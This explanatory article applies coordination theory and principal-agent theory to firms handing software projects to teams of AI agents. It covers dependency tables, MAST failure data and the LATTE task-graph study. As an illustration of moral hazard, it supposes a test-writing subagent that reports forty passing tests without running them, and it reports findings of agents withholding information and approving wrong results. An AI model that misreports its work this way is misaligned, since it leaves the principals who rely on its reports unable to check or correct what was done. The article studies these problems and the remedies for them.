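# Coordination theory and the principal-agent problem in delegating work to AI agents

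## Dividing work and handing it over: the two theories

Coordination theory is the study of how interdependent activities fit together. Principal-agent theory, a branch of economics, deals with situations where one party acts for another but has its own interests, and the other cannot fully see what it does. Researchers developed both theories largely to understand human organisations, but they are also relevant to the newer practice of firms handing projects to AI agents. These agents are systems, usually running on a language model, that choose and carry out steps towards an assigned goal.

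### A billing program as an example

Suppose a firm wants a new version of its billing program. It gives the job to a lead agent, an AI agent that splits a task and passes the parts to other AI agents, called subagents. Subagent A designs the database for customers, prices and payments. Subagent B writes the invoicing code, which uses that database. Subagent C writes and runs tests for the new program. They all share one code repository and one budget of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes and that providers commonly bill for.

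B cannot sensibly begin until A has settled the database's structure. If B assumes that a customer's address is in one field and A then splits it across four, the invoices will be wrong even though each subagent did decent work on its own.

Another kind of problem arises at the end, when C reports that it wrote forty tests and that the program passed them all. Nobody watched C run the tests, and the report would read the same whether C ran all forty, half of them, or none. The firm could run the tests itself, but that would use the time and tokens it was trying to save by handing the work over.

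Solving one of these problems does not help solve the other. Even if all three subagents were perfectly honest and diligent, B would still have to wait for A. If the firm had hired only C, to test a finished program, it would be no easier to tell whether C had run the tests.

### The terms, applied to the example

In coordination theory, an activity is a piece of work, and an actor is the person or program that performs it. A dependency is a relation between activities that constrains how or when actors can do them. B's need for A's design is a dependency, and so is the shared token budget, because C can't use tokens that A has spent. Malone and Crowston (1994) defined coordination as "managing dependencies between activities" in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*.

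A coordination mechanism is the extra work needed to manage a dependency between tasks. For example, the lead agent might hold B back until A has finished, then send B a notice with the design attached. Writing and reading that notice takes tokens, time and money, which make up the coordination cost. AI agents are also limited by the context window, the amount of text a language model can take into account at once. A lead agent that coordinated by reading every file its subagents produced could run out of room for anything else.

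In principal-agent theory, the principal hands over a task and the delegate takes it on. Economists call the second party "the agent", which is confusing when that party is an AI agent, so "delegate" is the safer word. The lead agent is both the firm's delegate and C's principal.

C's unseen test run is a case of moral hazard, where the principal cannot observe what the delegate does after taking on the task. Adverse selection arises when the delegate knows something about itself before taking on the task that the principal does not. For example, the lead agent might have to choose between two candidates for B's job, one of which is weak at the kind of database A has designed. If that candidate, or the company behind it, knows of the weakness and the lead agent does not, the lead agent may choose the weaker candidate.

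A contract is a rule that ties the delegate's reward to something the principal can observe. The firm could pay for each test that passes when the firm reruns it, but not for the delegate's care, which it can't observe. Agency loss is the difference between what the principal would get from a fully observed, fully aligned delegate and what it gets even with the contract. If C skips a test and a faulty invoice reaches a customer as a result, that is part of the agency loss.

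### Where the theories came from

Coordination theory grew out of work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on software for groups. In the late 1980s, firms were beginning to connect the computers on office workers' desks. Designers were writing programs, often called "groupware", that let several authors work on one document or sorted large numbers of electronic messages. Malone (1988) asked whether a theory of how people coordinate could guide the design of such products, or whether designers would continue to rely on intuition alone, in *What is Coordination Theory?*, a paper for a National Science Foundation workshop held at MIT in February 1988.

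Malone's earlier, narrower definition of coordination was the additional information processing that several connected actors perform and that a single actor with the same goals would not. This let him separate production tasks from coordination tasks. In the billing project, writing the invoicing code is production, while assigning it to B and telling B when to start is coordination.

Two years later, Malone and Crowston (1990), in *What is Coordination Theory and How Can It Help Design Cooperative Work Systems*, dropped the requirement that coordination involve several actors. They had become convinced that the essential elements of coordination arise whenever interdependent activities serve a goal, even if one actor performs all of them. This broader definition covers work given to a single AI agent. If a firm gave one AI agent the entire billing program, no messages would pass between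 A and B, but the agent would still have to design the database before writing code that relies on it.

Malone and Crowston's 1994 survey brought together results from computer science, economics, organisation theory and biology. They used the word "theory" with some hesitation, describing the field as "a collection of intriguing analogies, scattered results, and partial frameworks". The field included computers from the beginning, as actors as well as tools. *Coordination Theory and Collaboration Technology* presents a National Science Foundation initiative that covered autonomous units in human systems, computer systems and hybrids of the two. Applying coordination theory to a team of AI agents is therefore a smaller extension than one might expect.

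Principal-agent theory has older roots. *The Principal Agent Model*, an anthology introduced by the economist Jean-Jacques Laffont, begins with a passage by Adam Smith from 1776, then moves on to Kenneth Arrow's 1963 article on medical care and later to several papers on insurance. The term "moral hazard" comes from insurance, where an insured person may take fewer precautions and the insurer cannot see it.

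The general form dates from the 1970s. In *The Economic Theory of Agency*, Ross (1973) wrote that an agency relationship exists when one party acts "for, on behalf of, or as representative for" another in some domain of decisions, as between employee and employer or the state and the governed. In his model, the delegate chooses an act, the act and chance together produce a payoff, and the delegate receives a fee that depends on the payoff in a way both sides agreed on beforehand. Ross argued that even a principal who knows which act is best can't simply order it, because it is difficult to monitor which act the delegate chooses. Monitoring may be possible in principle and still cost more than it is worth.

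Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, applied the idea to companies, where managers run what others own, and defined agency costs. *The Lessons of Michael C Jensen* (2025) explains that Jensen's work is based on the idea that individuals pursue their own objectives and the resulting conflicts impose costs on organisations. On this view, different activities take different organisational forms because the forms differ in how well they contain those costs.

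In Ross's analysis, the interests of the two sides diverged only because they had different attitudes to risk. Harris and Raviv (1979) pointed out that most agency relationships contain a simpler conflict. Other things equal, the delegate would prefer to work less, while the principal is indifferent to the delegate's effort as long as his own share of the payoff stays the same. They credited Steven Shavell and Bengt Holmström with the most recent models of imperfect monitoring at the time. Holmström later shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in economics for work on contracts.

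### Two starting points

Malone and Crowston hold that without interdependence there is nothing to coordinate. They start from dependencies and treat conflict of interest as one of the conditions under which actors may have to manage them. But in 1990 they called situations with at least partly conflicting goals "nearly universal", and in 1994 they counted competition, along with cooperation, as a way of managing dependencies.

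Coordination theory treats conflict from the standpoint of an outside observer, who picks an overall goal and judges the joint result against it, whether or not any of the actors holds that goal. For example, the observer can ask how good a product is even if its two designers disagreed strongly about it, or how well a market distributes resources even if everyone in it is out for their own benefit. This approach allows analysis without settling what each actor wants, but it is less useful for predicting what actors will do when a mechanism conflicts with what they are rewarded for.

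A case in the 1994 survey illustrates the gap. Wanda Orlikowski had studied a large consulting firm that introduced Lotus Notes, a conferencing system in which staff could share what they knew. The firm rewarded people for knowing things that others did not, and many were reluctant to put effort into filling the database. Malone and Crowston suggested that performance appraisals include a record of how often colleagues used a person's contributions. This suggestion went beyond their own coordination theory and borrowed from principal-agent theory, in which it counts as a contract because it ties a reward to something the firm can observe.

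Principal-agent theory starts from differing interests and unequal information. Ross's basic model has one principal, one delegate and one act to choose. This simplicity makes sharp results possible. Malone and Crowston, in their work on coordination theory, cite one that they attribute to Jensen and Meckling: in some situations, no incentive can get the delegate to perform optimally from the principal's point of view. But a model with only one act can't address whether one task may start before another has finished.

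In a real project the two problems overlap, because many coordination mechanisms depend on truthful reports. A's notice to B manages a dependency only if it is true. If A announces that a design is finished but keeps changing it, B builds on a design that will change, and the fault looks like poor scheduling although a false report caused it. C's test report is also a coordination message, because the lead agent takes it as the signal that the program can go to the firm.

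### The incentives of a program module

In 1994, a firm that delegated work to software could sensibly have ignored principal-agent theory. Malone and Crowston listed incentives, motivations and emotions among the most important differences between human systems and others. They wrote that a program module's incentives are "usually easy to describe and completely controlled by a programmer". A test module of that period ran its forty tests or stopped with an error. It could contain mistakes, but it could not produce a persuasive account of tests it had skipped unless somebody had programmed it to.

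Subagent C is a different sort of program. The lead agent gives it an instruction in ordinary language, and how C responds depends on training that the model's provider carried out long before the billing project existed, without the firm's involvement. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, add several reasons for doubt. An AI agent takes on goals from different sources, and some of these goals conflict. People find it hard to state fully what they want. Employers can steer human workers with carefully designed pay, but how AI agents respond to incentives is less clear and depends on how developers trained and fine-tuned them. The AI agent's provider also has commercial interests.

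However, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen also observe that developers can program or train an AI agent's objective, which allows better control than an employer has over an employee's wishes. The 1994 remark is therefore still partly true. Control over an AI agent's incentives is considerable but incomplete, and it belongs mostly to the provider rather than to the firm that hands over the work.

The 1994 survey by Malone and Crowston offers a way to handle such a case. It proposes that abstract models of coordination include parameters for incentives, cognitive capacities and communication costs, much as the same aerodynamics covers birds and aeroplanes of very different weights. On that approach, modelling an AI agent means putting new values into an existing model. The value for incentives is the hard one to set, because it is unclear how far an AI agent has interests in the economist's sense.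 The firm has difficulty seeing what C did, whatever reason C might have for skipping a test. Uncertainty about C's interests matters more for the economist's usual remedy, tying payment to results, which helps only if C or its provider responds to payment.

### Coordination and cooperation

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, who work at the intersection of computer science and economics, combine the two theories in their July 2026 paper on teams of people and AI agents. They expect human workers to become managers of such teams, and they argue that successful collaboration depends on coordination and cooperation. Coordination means deciding who does what, and in what order, given the dependencies between tasks. Cooperation means that actors with their own interests put the common goal first, which requires incentives that make it worthwhile for them.

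They illustrate the difference with traffic. Drivers have to know whether to keep left or right, which is coordination. They also have to stay on that side even when crossing over would get them past a slow lorry, which is cooperation. In the billing project, ordering A's and B's work and dividing the token budget are coordination problems, while getting C to run the tests is a cooperation problem.

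Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen treat cooperation as separate from coordination and equal to it, whereas the 1994 survey treated it as one form of coordination. They justify the separation by remarking that the 1990 definition of coordination "puts aside" the actors' individual goals. That is fair to the formal definition, which mentions only interdependencies, activities and a goal to achieve, but less fair to the 1990 paper as a whole, in which Malone and Crowston say explicitly that working together "harmoniously" includes conflict. The separation is still practical for anyone designing such a team, because designing a better schedule and designing a better contract are different tasks.

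Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen go further, arguing that even the best-designed coordination mechanism will fail unless it fosters cooperation. This is too strong for ordinary software. A scheduler that distributes calculations over a hundred processors doesn't need their cooperation, because processors have no other goals. The claim fits a hundred employees much better, and how well it fits C depends on whether C behaves more like an employee or a processor when nobody is checking.

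## Malone and Crowston's framework of dependencies

If coordination means managing dependencies, anyone who designs a team has to know which dependencies exist and how to manage each one. Malone and Crowston drew up such a list in their 1994 survey. They sorted coordination problems by the dependency that causes them, because economists, organisation theorists and computer scientists had often studied the same problem under different names.

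| Dependency | Mechanisms that can manage it |
|---|---|
| Shared resources | First come, first served; priority order; budgets; a manager's decision; market-like bidding |
| Shared resources: task assignment | The same as for any shared resource |
| Producer/consumer: prerequisite | Notification, sequencing, tracking |
| Producer/consumer: transfer | Inventory management, such as just-in-time delivery |
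| Producer/consumer: usability | Standardisation, asking users, letting users take part in the design |
| Simultaneity | Scheduling, synchronisation |
| Task/subtask | Choosing goals, breaking a task into parts |

They offered the list as a beginning and made no claim that it was complete.

### The dependencies one by one

A shared-resource dependency exists when several activities need the same limited resource, such as money, storage space or somebody's time. Malone and Crowston's example is a workshop where three workers need one machine. The workers can use it in order of arrival, or each can have a time slot fixed in advance, which is a kind of budget. A manager can decide who uses the machine whenever two workers want it at once, or the workers can bid for it. An operating system has the same problem when several programs need the processor and memory.

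Task assignment is a special case in which the scarce resource is the time of whoever could do the work, so any way of sharing a machine could also be used to assign tasks. Malone and Crowston mention a 1983 proposal by Turoff that employees of a large organisation bid for the internal projects they want to work on. Bidding takes much more communication than a manager's decision, but they pointed out that this would matter less once computer networks were widespread. Processors in a network can bid for calculations similarly.

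In a producer/consumer relationship, one activity makes something that another uses, as when B's invoicing code uses A's database design. Often the producer's work is a prerequisite, meaning it has to be finished before the consumer can start. For example, the engineer who will plan a car part's manufacture knows she can begin when the designer's finished drawing arrives in her in-box. Similarly, designers of parallel computers have to work out which calculations can run at the same time and which must wait for the results of others.

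The product also has to get from one activity to the other. A factory can time its deliveries so that parts arrive just as workers need them, or it can keep a stock of finished parts. Computer scientists use a similar stock, called a buffer, to stop a fast process from overwhelming a slow one that uses its output. When the product is information, people usually call this transfer communication.

Even a product that arrives on time may be unusable by the activity that receives it. Assembly lines deal with this problem by using standard parts, and programs that exchange data use standard formats. Some manufacturers have product designers work with production planners so that the design is easy to make. In the billing project, the mismatch between A's address fields and B's code is a usability problem.

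Simultaneity covers activities that must, or must not, happen at the same time. People who schedule a meeting have to find a time when everyone can attend. Programmers often have to prevent activities from overlapping. Suppose an account holds $100, and one process adds $20 while another adds $30. If both read the old balance before either writes a new one, the account ends up with $120 or $130 instead of $150. Programmers prevent this by letting only one process at a time read and update the balance.

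A task/subtask dependency exists when several activities together serve one goal. Managers can break the goals they receive into tasks for their staff, whether by function, product, customer or region. Programmers similarly divide a program into modules. A goal can also emerge from existing activities. Several people may realise that what they are already doing could, with small additions, achieve a new goal, as when researchers from different fields form a group. Malone and Crowston observed that people are often more committed to a goal they have found in this way than to one a superior has assigned.

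Malone and Crowston expected researchers to find many more dependencies. For example, two divisions of a company that serve the same customer share a reputation, because the customer judges the whole company by what either division does.

### Replacing one mechanism with another

According to *Coordination Theory*, a ten-year retrospective by Crowston, Rubleske and Howison (2005), the theory's main claim is that dependencies and the mechanisms for managing them are general. The same dependency occurs in very different organisations, and a mechanism that manages it in one may manage it in another. Two organisations with the same goal will carry out roughly the same activities and face the same dependencies, but they can choose different mechanisms, so each row of the 1994 table lists alternative mechanisms.

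In 1967 James Thompson distinguished three patterns of dependence between organisational units and matched each with one typical form of coordination. Units that only contribute to the same whole rely on standard rules, units that work in sequence rely on plans, and units that pass work back and forth adjust to each other as they go. Crowston, in *A Taxonomy Of Organizational Dependencies and Coordination Mechanisms*, objected that such descriptions are too general to show how else an organisation might arrange its work. Like artificial intelligence researchers, he described dependencies between activities, whereas most organisation theorists had described them between people or departments. This lets a designer move an activity from one actor to another and see which dependencies remain.

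Crowston's main example is a minicomputer manufacturer that had to fix faults in its software. Customers reported problems to a response centre, where staff assigned tasks by expertise, passing each report to the engineer who specialised in the faulty part of the system. The company could instead have given each report to the next free engineer. That would have spread the work more evenly and reduced the need for engineers to coordinate their changes for a single fault, but it would have made less use of each engineer's specialist knowledge.

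A more radical possibility was to have every interested engineer read the report and bid an estimate of the time or cost of the repair, with the job going to the lowest bidder. In principle this combines the advantages of the other two arrangements, because the job goes to the best person available at the time. According to Crowston, the person assigning the job has to know who might do it, describe it in terms they all understand and be able to compare the bids. The engineers have to be able to judge how long a repair will take. Many people also have to read each report, which takes a lot of labor unless software does much of the work.

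Crowston assumed that bidders would estimate honestly, or at least did not address whether they would. An engineer who wants an interesting job may falsely promise to finish it in a day, and principal-agent theory explains such cases better than coordination theory does.

*Coordination of Free/Libre Open Source Software development* provides some evidence on how general the mechanisms are. It compares three successful open-source projects with published accounts of a proprietary one. The open-source developers managed dependencies between tasks much as the proprietary developers did, but matched tasks to people in clearly different ways. This fits the claim that different organisations face the same dependencies and may manage them differently, though a few software projects can't establish it for organisations in general. Crowston and colleagues acknowledged that most researchers who applied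 the typology had assumed, without testing, that the mechanisms were general.

### The method, from a restaurant to the billing project

The table is the basis for a method of redesigning work. An analyst lists the activities and the actors who perform them, then looks for dependencies, mainly by noting where one activity produces something that another needs. She identifies the mechanism that manages each dependency, considers alternatives and substitutes one. The new mechanism adds work, so she has to check what that work depends on. She can also start with an existing mechanism, such as a meeting or a form, and ask what dependency it manages.

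Crowston and colleagues demonstrate the method on a restaurant. Cooking produces food and eating consumes it, and the waiter's job is largely to manage the dependencies between the two. Taking the order manages usability, by making sure the kitchen cooks something the customer wants, and carrying the plate manages transfer. If the restaurant gives customers a terminal that sends orders to the kitchen, the waiter no longer has to take them.

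The waiter also creates a new dependency, because he can't serve a dish until the cook has finished it and has to know when it's ready. Either the cook notifies him, by shouting, ringing a bell or paging him, or he keeps checking the kitchen. A restaurant that has bought pagers for this can also use them elsewhere, for example to tell the host that a table is clean.

The billing project contains every kind of dependency in the 1994 table. The last column below shows what the substitute mechanism would need in order to work.

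| Dependency | Where it arises | One mechanism | A substitute | What the substitute needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | A, B and C use one token budget | The lead agent gives each a fixed share | Each asks the lead agent for tokens as it needs them | Room for the requests in the lead agent's context window |
| Task assignment | Some AI agent has to write the invoicing code | The lead agent picks B | Several candidates bid for the job | A common way to describe the job and compare bids |
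| Prerequisite | B needs A's finished design | The lead agent holds B back, then notifies it | B checks the repository until the design appears | A sign that the design is final and no longer a draft |
| Transfer | The design has to reach B | The lead agent attaches it to the notice | B fetches it from the repository | B's knowledge of the right file and version |
| Usability | B's code has to handle A's address fields | Both follow a format fixed in advance | A asks B what it needs before settling the design | B's availability while A is still designing |
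| Simultaneity | A and B must not change the same file at once | The lead agent schedules turns | Whichever opens the file first locks it | A way for the other to learn that the file is free |
| Task/subtask | The parts have to add up to a billing program | The lead agent splits the work into database, invoicing and tests | Each subagent builds one type of invoice, from database to tests | Agreement on the database that all of them now build |

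Some substitutions replace one kind of dependency with another. If A and B follow a fixed address format, they never need to be active at the same time. If A consults B instead, the design may suit the invoices better, but the lead agent has to start B early, and the conversation uses extra compute.

An analyst could continue this way for a long time, since every mechanism has needs of its own. Crowston answers with Herbert Simon's argument that most things are only weakly connected with most others, so a tolerable description can leave out nearly all the possible interactions. In practice, the analysis can stop once managing another dependency would be more trouble than ignoring it. The table doesn't provide the estimates needed to judge this, so it lists two ways for the lead agent to make B wait for A but gives no grounds for choosing between them.

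### Flow, sharing and fit

The categories in the 1994 table overlap, and nothing in it shows why there should be only these. Crowston's taxonomy (a 1994 working paper, published as a book chapter in 2003) derives the categories from a simple model. Each task has preconditions (the resources it needs before it can start) and effects (the resources it produces). Resources include information and actors' effort. In this model, two tasks can depend on each other only if both need the same resource, both produce it, or one produces it and the other needs it.

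Malone, Crowston and colleagues (1999), in *Tools for inventing organizations*, gave these patterns short names:

- Flow: one activity produces a resource that another uses. Managing it means getting the right thing to the right place at the right time, which corresponds to usability, transfer and prerequisite in the older table.
- Sharing: several activities use the same resource, such as a machine, a budget or a person's time.
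- Fit: several activities together produce one resource. Engineers who separately design a car's engine, transmission and body need the pieces to go together. Their examples of mechanisms are Boeing's simulations of whole aircraft and Microsoft's practice of assembling its software every day.

Malone and Crowston's working hypothesis was that every other dependency is a special case or a combination of these. Simultaneity is the hardest to accommodate. Crowston suggested treating a meeting, or two people lifting a piano, as one activity that needs several people at once instead of several activities that must coincide. He admitted that this sometimes creates an unnatural combined task.

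Crowston also distinguished the kinds of resource that tasks can share. Several people can use the same information at the same time. Only one person can use a tool at a time, but others can use it afterward, so scheduling resolves the conflict. Raw material is used up, so a conflict over it requires getting more or dropping one of the tasks. Because tokens are also used up, C gains nothing by waiting once A has exhausted the budget.

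Fit was the most useful addition for work like the billing project. The 1994 survey had treated the parts of a complex product mainly as a source of dependencies between the activities of designing them, and had not given these dependencies their own row. Crowston distinguished several cases. If two tasks would produce the same thing, one is unnecessary, as when two customers report the same fault and the company can repair it once. If two tasks determine different aspects of one thing, the actors may have to negotiate. In his example, the engineers of two software modules have to agree on the interface between them.

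The lead agent can treat the dependency between A's database and B's invoicing code as flow or fit. If it is flow, A finishes the design and B adapts to it. Treating it as fit means that A and B are each building half of something, and the lead agent should have them agree on the interface before either starts so that they could work at the same time. The choice depends on how much of the interface they can settle in advance, which can't be determined from the taxonomy for a particular project.

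### The Process Handbook

In 1994 Malone and Crowston hoped somebody would compile a "handbook" of dependencies and mechanisms. A group at MIT was already building one called the Process Handbook, an online database of business activities, some from real companies and some generic. The 1999 paper gives a total of over 3,400 activities, although its own breakdown, dated October 1996, adds up to only 1,955.

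The Handbook broke business processes into parts, as most process diagrams do, and also arranged them by type. Selling by mail order and selling in a shop are both types of selling, so each inherits the steps of the general process except those it replaces. For example, mail-order selling replaces the step of identifying likely customers with obtaining mailing lists. A user could move from an activity to its parts, to the larger process it belongs to, or to more specialised or more general versions of it.

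Malone and colleagues tried the Handbook on a company they call Firm A, working with AT Kearney, one of the firm's consultants. The firm was growing fast, and its business units hoarded job candidates or bid against each other for the same person. A team of about eight people looked up hiring in the Handbook and found it listed as a type of buying, so they looked at how other companies deal with suppliers. Motorola's system for rating suppliers, for instance, gave them the idea of rating recruiters.

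The team then used the list of mechanisms for sharing. Firm A's recruiters had to divide their time among the open positions, and managers assigned each search to a recruiter. Under the scheme that interested the team most, recruiters would bid for a search by estimating how long it would take. A recruiter who had just filled a programming job and still knew three good candidates could bid low for the next one. The firm would later adjust the recruiter's fee if the search took much more or less time than the bid. That adjustment is a contract in the economist's sense, and it addresses recruiters' temptation to promise too much.

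Firm A had not implemented any of these ideas when the project ended, and the researchers did not measure the results of the brainstorming. The trial showed that the Handbook could help a team think of alternatives, but not whether a firm would do better with them.

### What happens when coordination becomes cheaper

Separately from the categories above, Malone and Crowston asked in their 1994 survey what would happen if computers considerably reduced some of the costs of coordination, as seemed likely. They used transport as their model. When trains and cars made travel cheaper, people first used them in place of horse-drawn carriages, then began to travel more, and eventually built suburbs and shopping malls, which would make little sense without cheap transport.

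Malone and Crowston expected computers to first replace some human coordination, as they had in the back offices of banks and insurance companies. Lower costs would then increase the total amount of coordination, possibly by enough to cancel the original saving. In one organisation that Malone and Crowston had studied with other researchers, a computer conferencing system helped to remove a layer of middle managers. Several years later, the organisation had created almost as many new positions at the same grade for specialists who did more complex analysis.

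Finally, structures that had needed too much coordination would become practical. One was the "adhocracy", an organisation of shifting project teams that requires much unplanned communication. Another was greater use of markets. Buying from another firm often takes more coordination than doing the work in-house, so a general fall in coordination costs should favour buying and lead to smaller firms. After airlines introduced computerised reservations, the share of bookings made through travel agents rose from 35% to 70%. At the extreme, Malone and Rockart imagined "overnight armies" of thousands of people who would assemble electronically, work on a problem for a few hours or days and disband.

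The argument predicts the direction of changes but not their size, and it doesn't settle who will make the decisions. On that question, Malone and Crowston drew on work by Gurbaxani and Whang that used principal-agent theory. When computers mainly make it cheaper to bring information to headquarters, firms centralise, as the Otis Elevator Company did with its repair calls. When computers mainly make it easier to check on employees, firms can leave more decisions to them. One insurance company gave its salespeople more freedom after finding a better way to monitor their overall performance. A study of 42 American local governments, however, found that computers tended to strengthen whoever already had power, because those people influenced the decisions about computers.

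An AI agent can read a notice and reply within seconds, so many coordination mechanisms cost less with agents than with people. If the transport analogy holds, firms will spend part of that saving on more coordination. Their total token bill could then rise even though each message costs less.

### Whether coordination theory is a theory

Some critics objected to the name "coordination theory" because they saw a theory as a set of statements that researchers can test and use to make predictions, whereas coordination theory offers a definition and a table. Crowston and colleagues replied that theories consist of concepts as well as laws. Concepts help researchers decide what to look for and connect observations that would otherwise seem unrelated. Following the philosopher Abraham Kaplan, they described coordination theory as a "pattern model", which explains an event by showing that it fits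 a known pattern. For example, a plane waiting on the runway for a gate and a program waiting for memory both fit the pattern of a shared resource.

The reply is a fair defence of the theory's usefulness, but it largely accepts the criticism. Crowston had already granted that a taxonomy is not a theory. He claimed that some coordination mechanism is necessary wherever a dependency causes a problem. This is hard to disprove, because almost anything people do about the problem counts as a mechanism. A more demanding test would be to give two teams the same project, change one mechanism for one of them, and predict which team finishes sooner or spends less. The theory makes no such prediction for most rows of the table. Malone and Smith's models of task assignment are an exception, because they compare the costs of several mechanisms.

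In the retrospective, Crowston and his co-authors agreed that the lack of testable propositions was a weakness. They suggested that future propositions might name factors that are necessary, though not sufficient, for a process to be well coordinated. They also wrote that researchers were still far from knowing the full range of mechanisms for any dependency, let alone when to prefer one mechanism over another.

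The same retrospective contains a study of how other researchers had used the theory. Crowston and his co-authors found 287 works published between 1989 and 2004 that cited one of the theory's main papers. They obtained and classified the text of 232.

| Use of the theory | Works |
|---|---|
| Mention only | 115 |
| The definition of coordination | 63 |
| The definition and the model of actors, tasks and resources | 10 |
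| The typology of dependencies and mechanisms | 46 |

The categories add up to 234, two more than the stated total, but the difference is too small to affect the overall findings. About half of the works only mentioned the theory. A fifth, or 46, used its most distinctive part, and Malone and his associates had written 11 of these. The count of citing works is a minimum, because the databases left out many book chapters. Crowston and colleagues thought that the place of publication had also limited the theory's reach. The survey was meant to connect computer science with organisation research, but it appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys*, which is well known to computer scientists and hardly known to organisation researchers.

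The definition is still used, for example in Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen's paper on teams of people and AI agents. Designers of such teams have been slower to take up the older research on mechanisms, according to La Malfa and colleagues (2025). In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, they argue that much work on groups of language models borrows the vocabulary of multi-agent systems, the field that studies how autonomous programs interact, without engaging with its principles. They warn that researchers may re-solve problems that the older field has already dealt with.

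The wait between A and B is one such problem. The retrospective describes a catalogue by Chen and Decker of 17 mechanisms for handling dependencies between the tasks of autonomous programs. Some avoid the dependency. In others, one program makes a commitment to the other in advance, checks repeatedly whether a result is ready, or leaves the coordination to a third party. A lead agent that holds B back until A has finished is a simple case of third-party coordination.

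## Splitting a task among AI agents and passing results on

A lead agent has to define A's and B's jobs and notice that one depends on the other before it can make B wait for A. Once A has finished, the lead agent has to get A's design to B, and someone has to check whether the invoices are right. In Malone and Crowston's framework, these are task/subtask and producer/consumer dependencies. With AI agents, the hardest part is ensuring usability, meaning that B understands and can use what A has produced.

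### From the goal to a checked result

The lead agent starts with the firm's request and whatever it can learn about the old program, and writes a list of subtasks with a description of each. The split is wrong if subtasks overlap or one is missing. For example, if the lead agent leaves out the subtask of moving existing customers' records into the new database, the firm can't send invoices even if A, B and C all do their jobs perfectly.

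The lead agent works out a graph of prerequisites from the list, in which an arrow from A to B means that B can't start until A has finished. Subtasks with no unfinished prerequisites can run at the same time. If an arrow is missing, the subagent doing B starts too early and has to guess A's design. An unnecessary arrow only wastes time, because a subagent waits for something it doesn't need. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen give the example of Gas Town, Steve Yegge's framework for running many AI coding agents. It favours speed over precision, and graphs of this kind are among the measures that keep its output useful.

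When A finishes, the lead agent has A's files, its closing message and perhaps a long record of how A arrived at the design. B's context window may not hold all of this, so the lead agent selects what B needs and adds it to B's instructions. This selection can lose context. For example, A may have tried a single address field and dropped it because it didn't work for foreign customers. If the lead agent doesn't pass that reason on, B may well put the single field back.

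B can also receive everything and misread it. Suppose A's database has a "price" field that holds the price before tax, but B assumes it includes tax. B's code then runs without an error, but every invoice is too low.

Finally, whoever checks the work compares the finished program with the firm's request, and either accepts it or sends part of it back. If C writes its tests from B's code instead of the request, the program will pass them despite B's mistake about tax.

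### What MAST counted

In 2025 Mert Cemri and colleagues published MAST, a taxonomy of failures in teams of language models that many later researchers have used. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gives an early account of the work, in which expert annotators identified fourteen kinds of failure across five open-source frameworks and 150 tasks. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), the published data cover more than 1,600 records from seven frameworks. The fourteen kinds fall into three groups, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports their shares in a version of the data with just over 200 records.

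| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 41.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction; acting outside the assigned role |
| Misalignment between AI agents | 36.9% | Not asking when something is unclear; withholding information; ignoring another AI agent's input |
| Verification | 21.3% | Stopping too early; approving a wrong result |

Cemri and colleagues concluded that better language models alone would not remove these failures, because even organisations of very capable people fail when they are badly structured. They also tried clearer roles and better orchestration, but found that these were not enough either.

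Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, attribute 79% of the failures in MAST to specification and coordination rather than the limits of the underlying model. This figure is the sum of MAST's first two groups of failures, which don't fully support that attribution. The first group includes AI agents that ignored an explicit instruction, which a better model may do less often. The percentages also come from systems from 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to how often current AI agents fail.

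In later research, the categories have held up better than the percentages. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies them to AI agents that carry out investigations, and reports that verification failures strongly predicted failure of the whole task. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the teams in MAST shared an orchestrator and a workspace. AI agents that work for different principals and keep private information can fail in further ways. For example, one may never discover that another has the ability it needs. Other failures have counterparts in MAST but become more severe, such as when a lead agent does not ask for clarification when it should.

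### A task graph that changes during the work

A lead agent that splits the work badly at the start can correct the split later. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026) introduces LATTE, a system in which subagents help to correct it. The lead agent first has up to five turns to draw a graph of subtasks and their prerequisites. The team then works in rounds, and the graph records which agent has each subtask and whether it is pending, assigned, in progress, done or verified.

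A subagent can add unplanned work it finds to the graph, claim any subtask that is ready, and mark its own as done. Only the lead agent can assign subtasks, take back one that has stalled, close one without the subagent's report, or order a check. Mieczkowski and colleagues divided the powers this way because a subagent knows its own piece best but can't see how a change would affect the rest. The system applies changes one at a time, so two subagents can't alter the graph in conflicting ways.

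LATTE also limits what each AI agent reads. A subagent receives descriptions of its own subtask and the ones directly before it. The lead agent sees the graph and the team's messages, but not the full record of any agent's work. This saves room in the context window but can lose useful information. In a longer version of the billing project, a subagent two steps after A would learn why A dropped the single address field only if someone had written the reason down or passed it on.

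Mieczkowski and colleagues tested five team designs, each with five AI agents, on three tasks they had devised: exploring a data set with planted properties, repairing planted faults in a signal-processing library, and extending a text-processing library. They ran each combination of design, task and language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.2) ten times, for a total of 300 trials. For the question of splitting and ordering work, the best comparison is with an otherwise similar team whose graph couldn't change after planning.

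| Task | Accuracy with LATTE | Accuracy with a fixed graph |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring data | 96% | 88% |
| Repairing faults | 100% | 44% |
| Extending a library | 40% | 40% |

The pattern makes sense because the instructions for extending the library named all the required functions, so the lead agent could draw a good graph at the outset and had little left to discover. In the repair task, by contrast, a team could confirm some repairs only after fixing other functions that those repairs relied on. Even where accuracy was the same, LATTE used fewer tokens and less time. Its successful trials averaged 148,000 tokens and 3.5 minutes over all three tasks, compared with 297,000 tokens and 6 minutes for the fixed graph.

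LATTE's overall accuracy was 79.7%. MetaGPT, which gives agents fixed roles such as product manager and engineer, reached 33.9%. A lead agent with subagents but no shared graph reached 70.1%, and a team without a lead agent reached 73.9%. The difference between LATTE and the team without a lead agent is small enough to be due to chance. But agents clearly overwrote each other's work less often with LATTE, at 4.3 times per trial, compared with 22.8 for the lead agent without a shared graph and 35.4 for the team without a lead agent.

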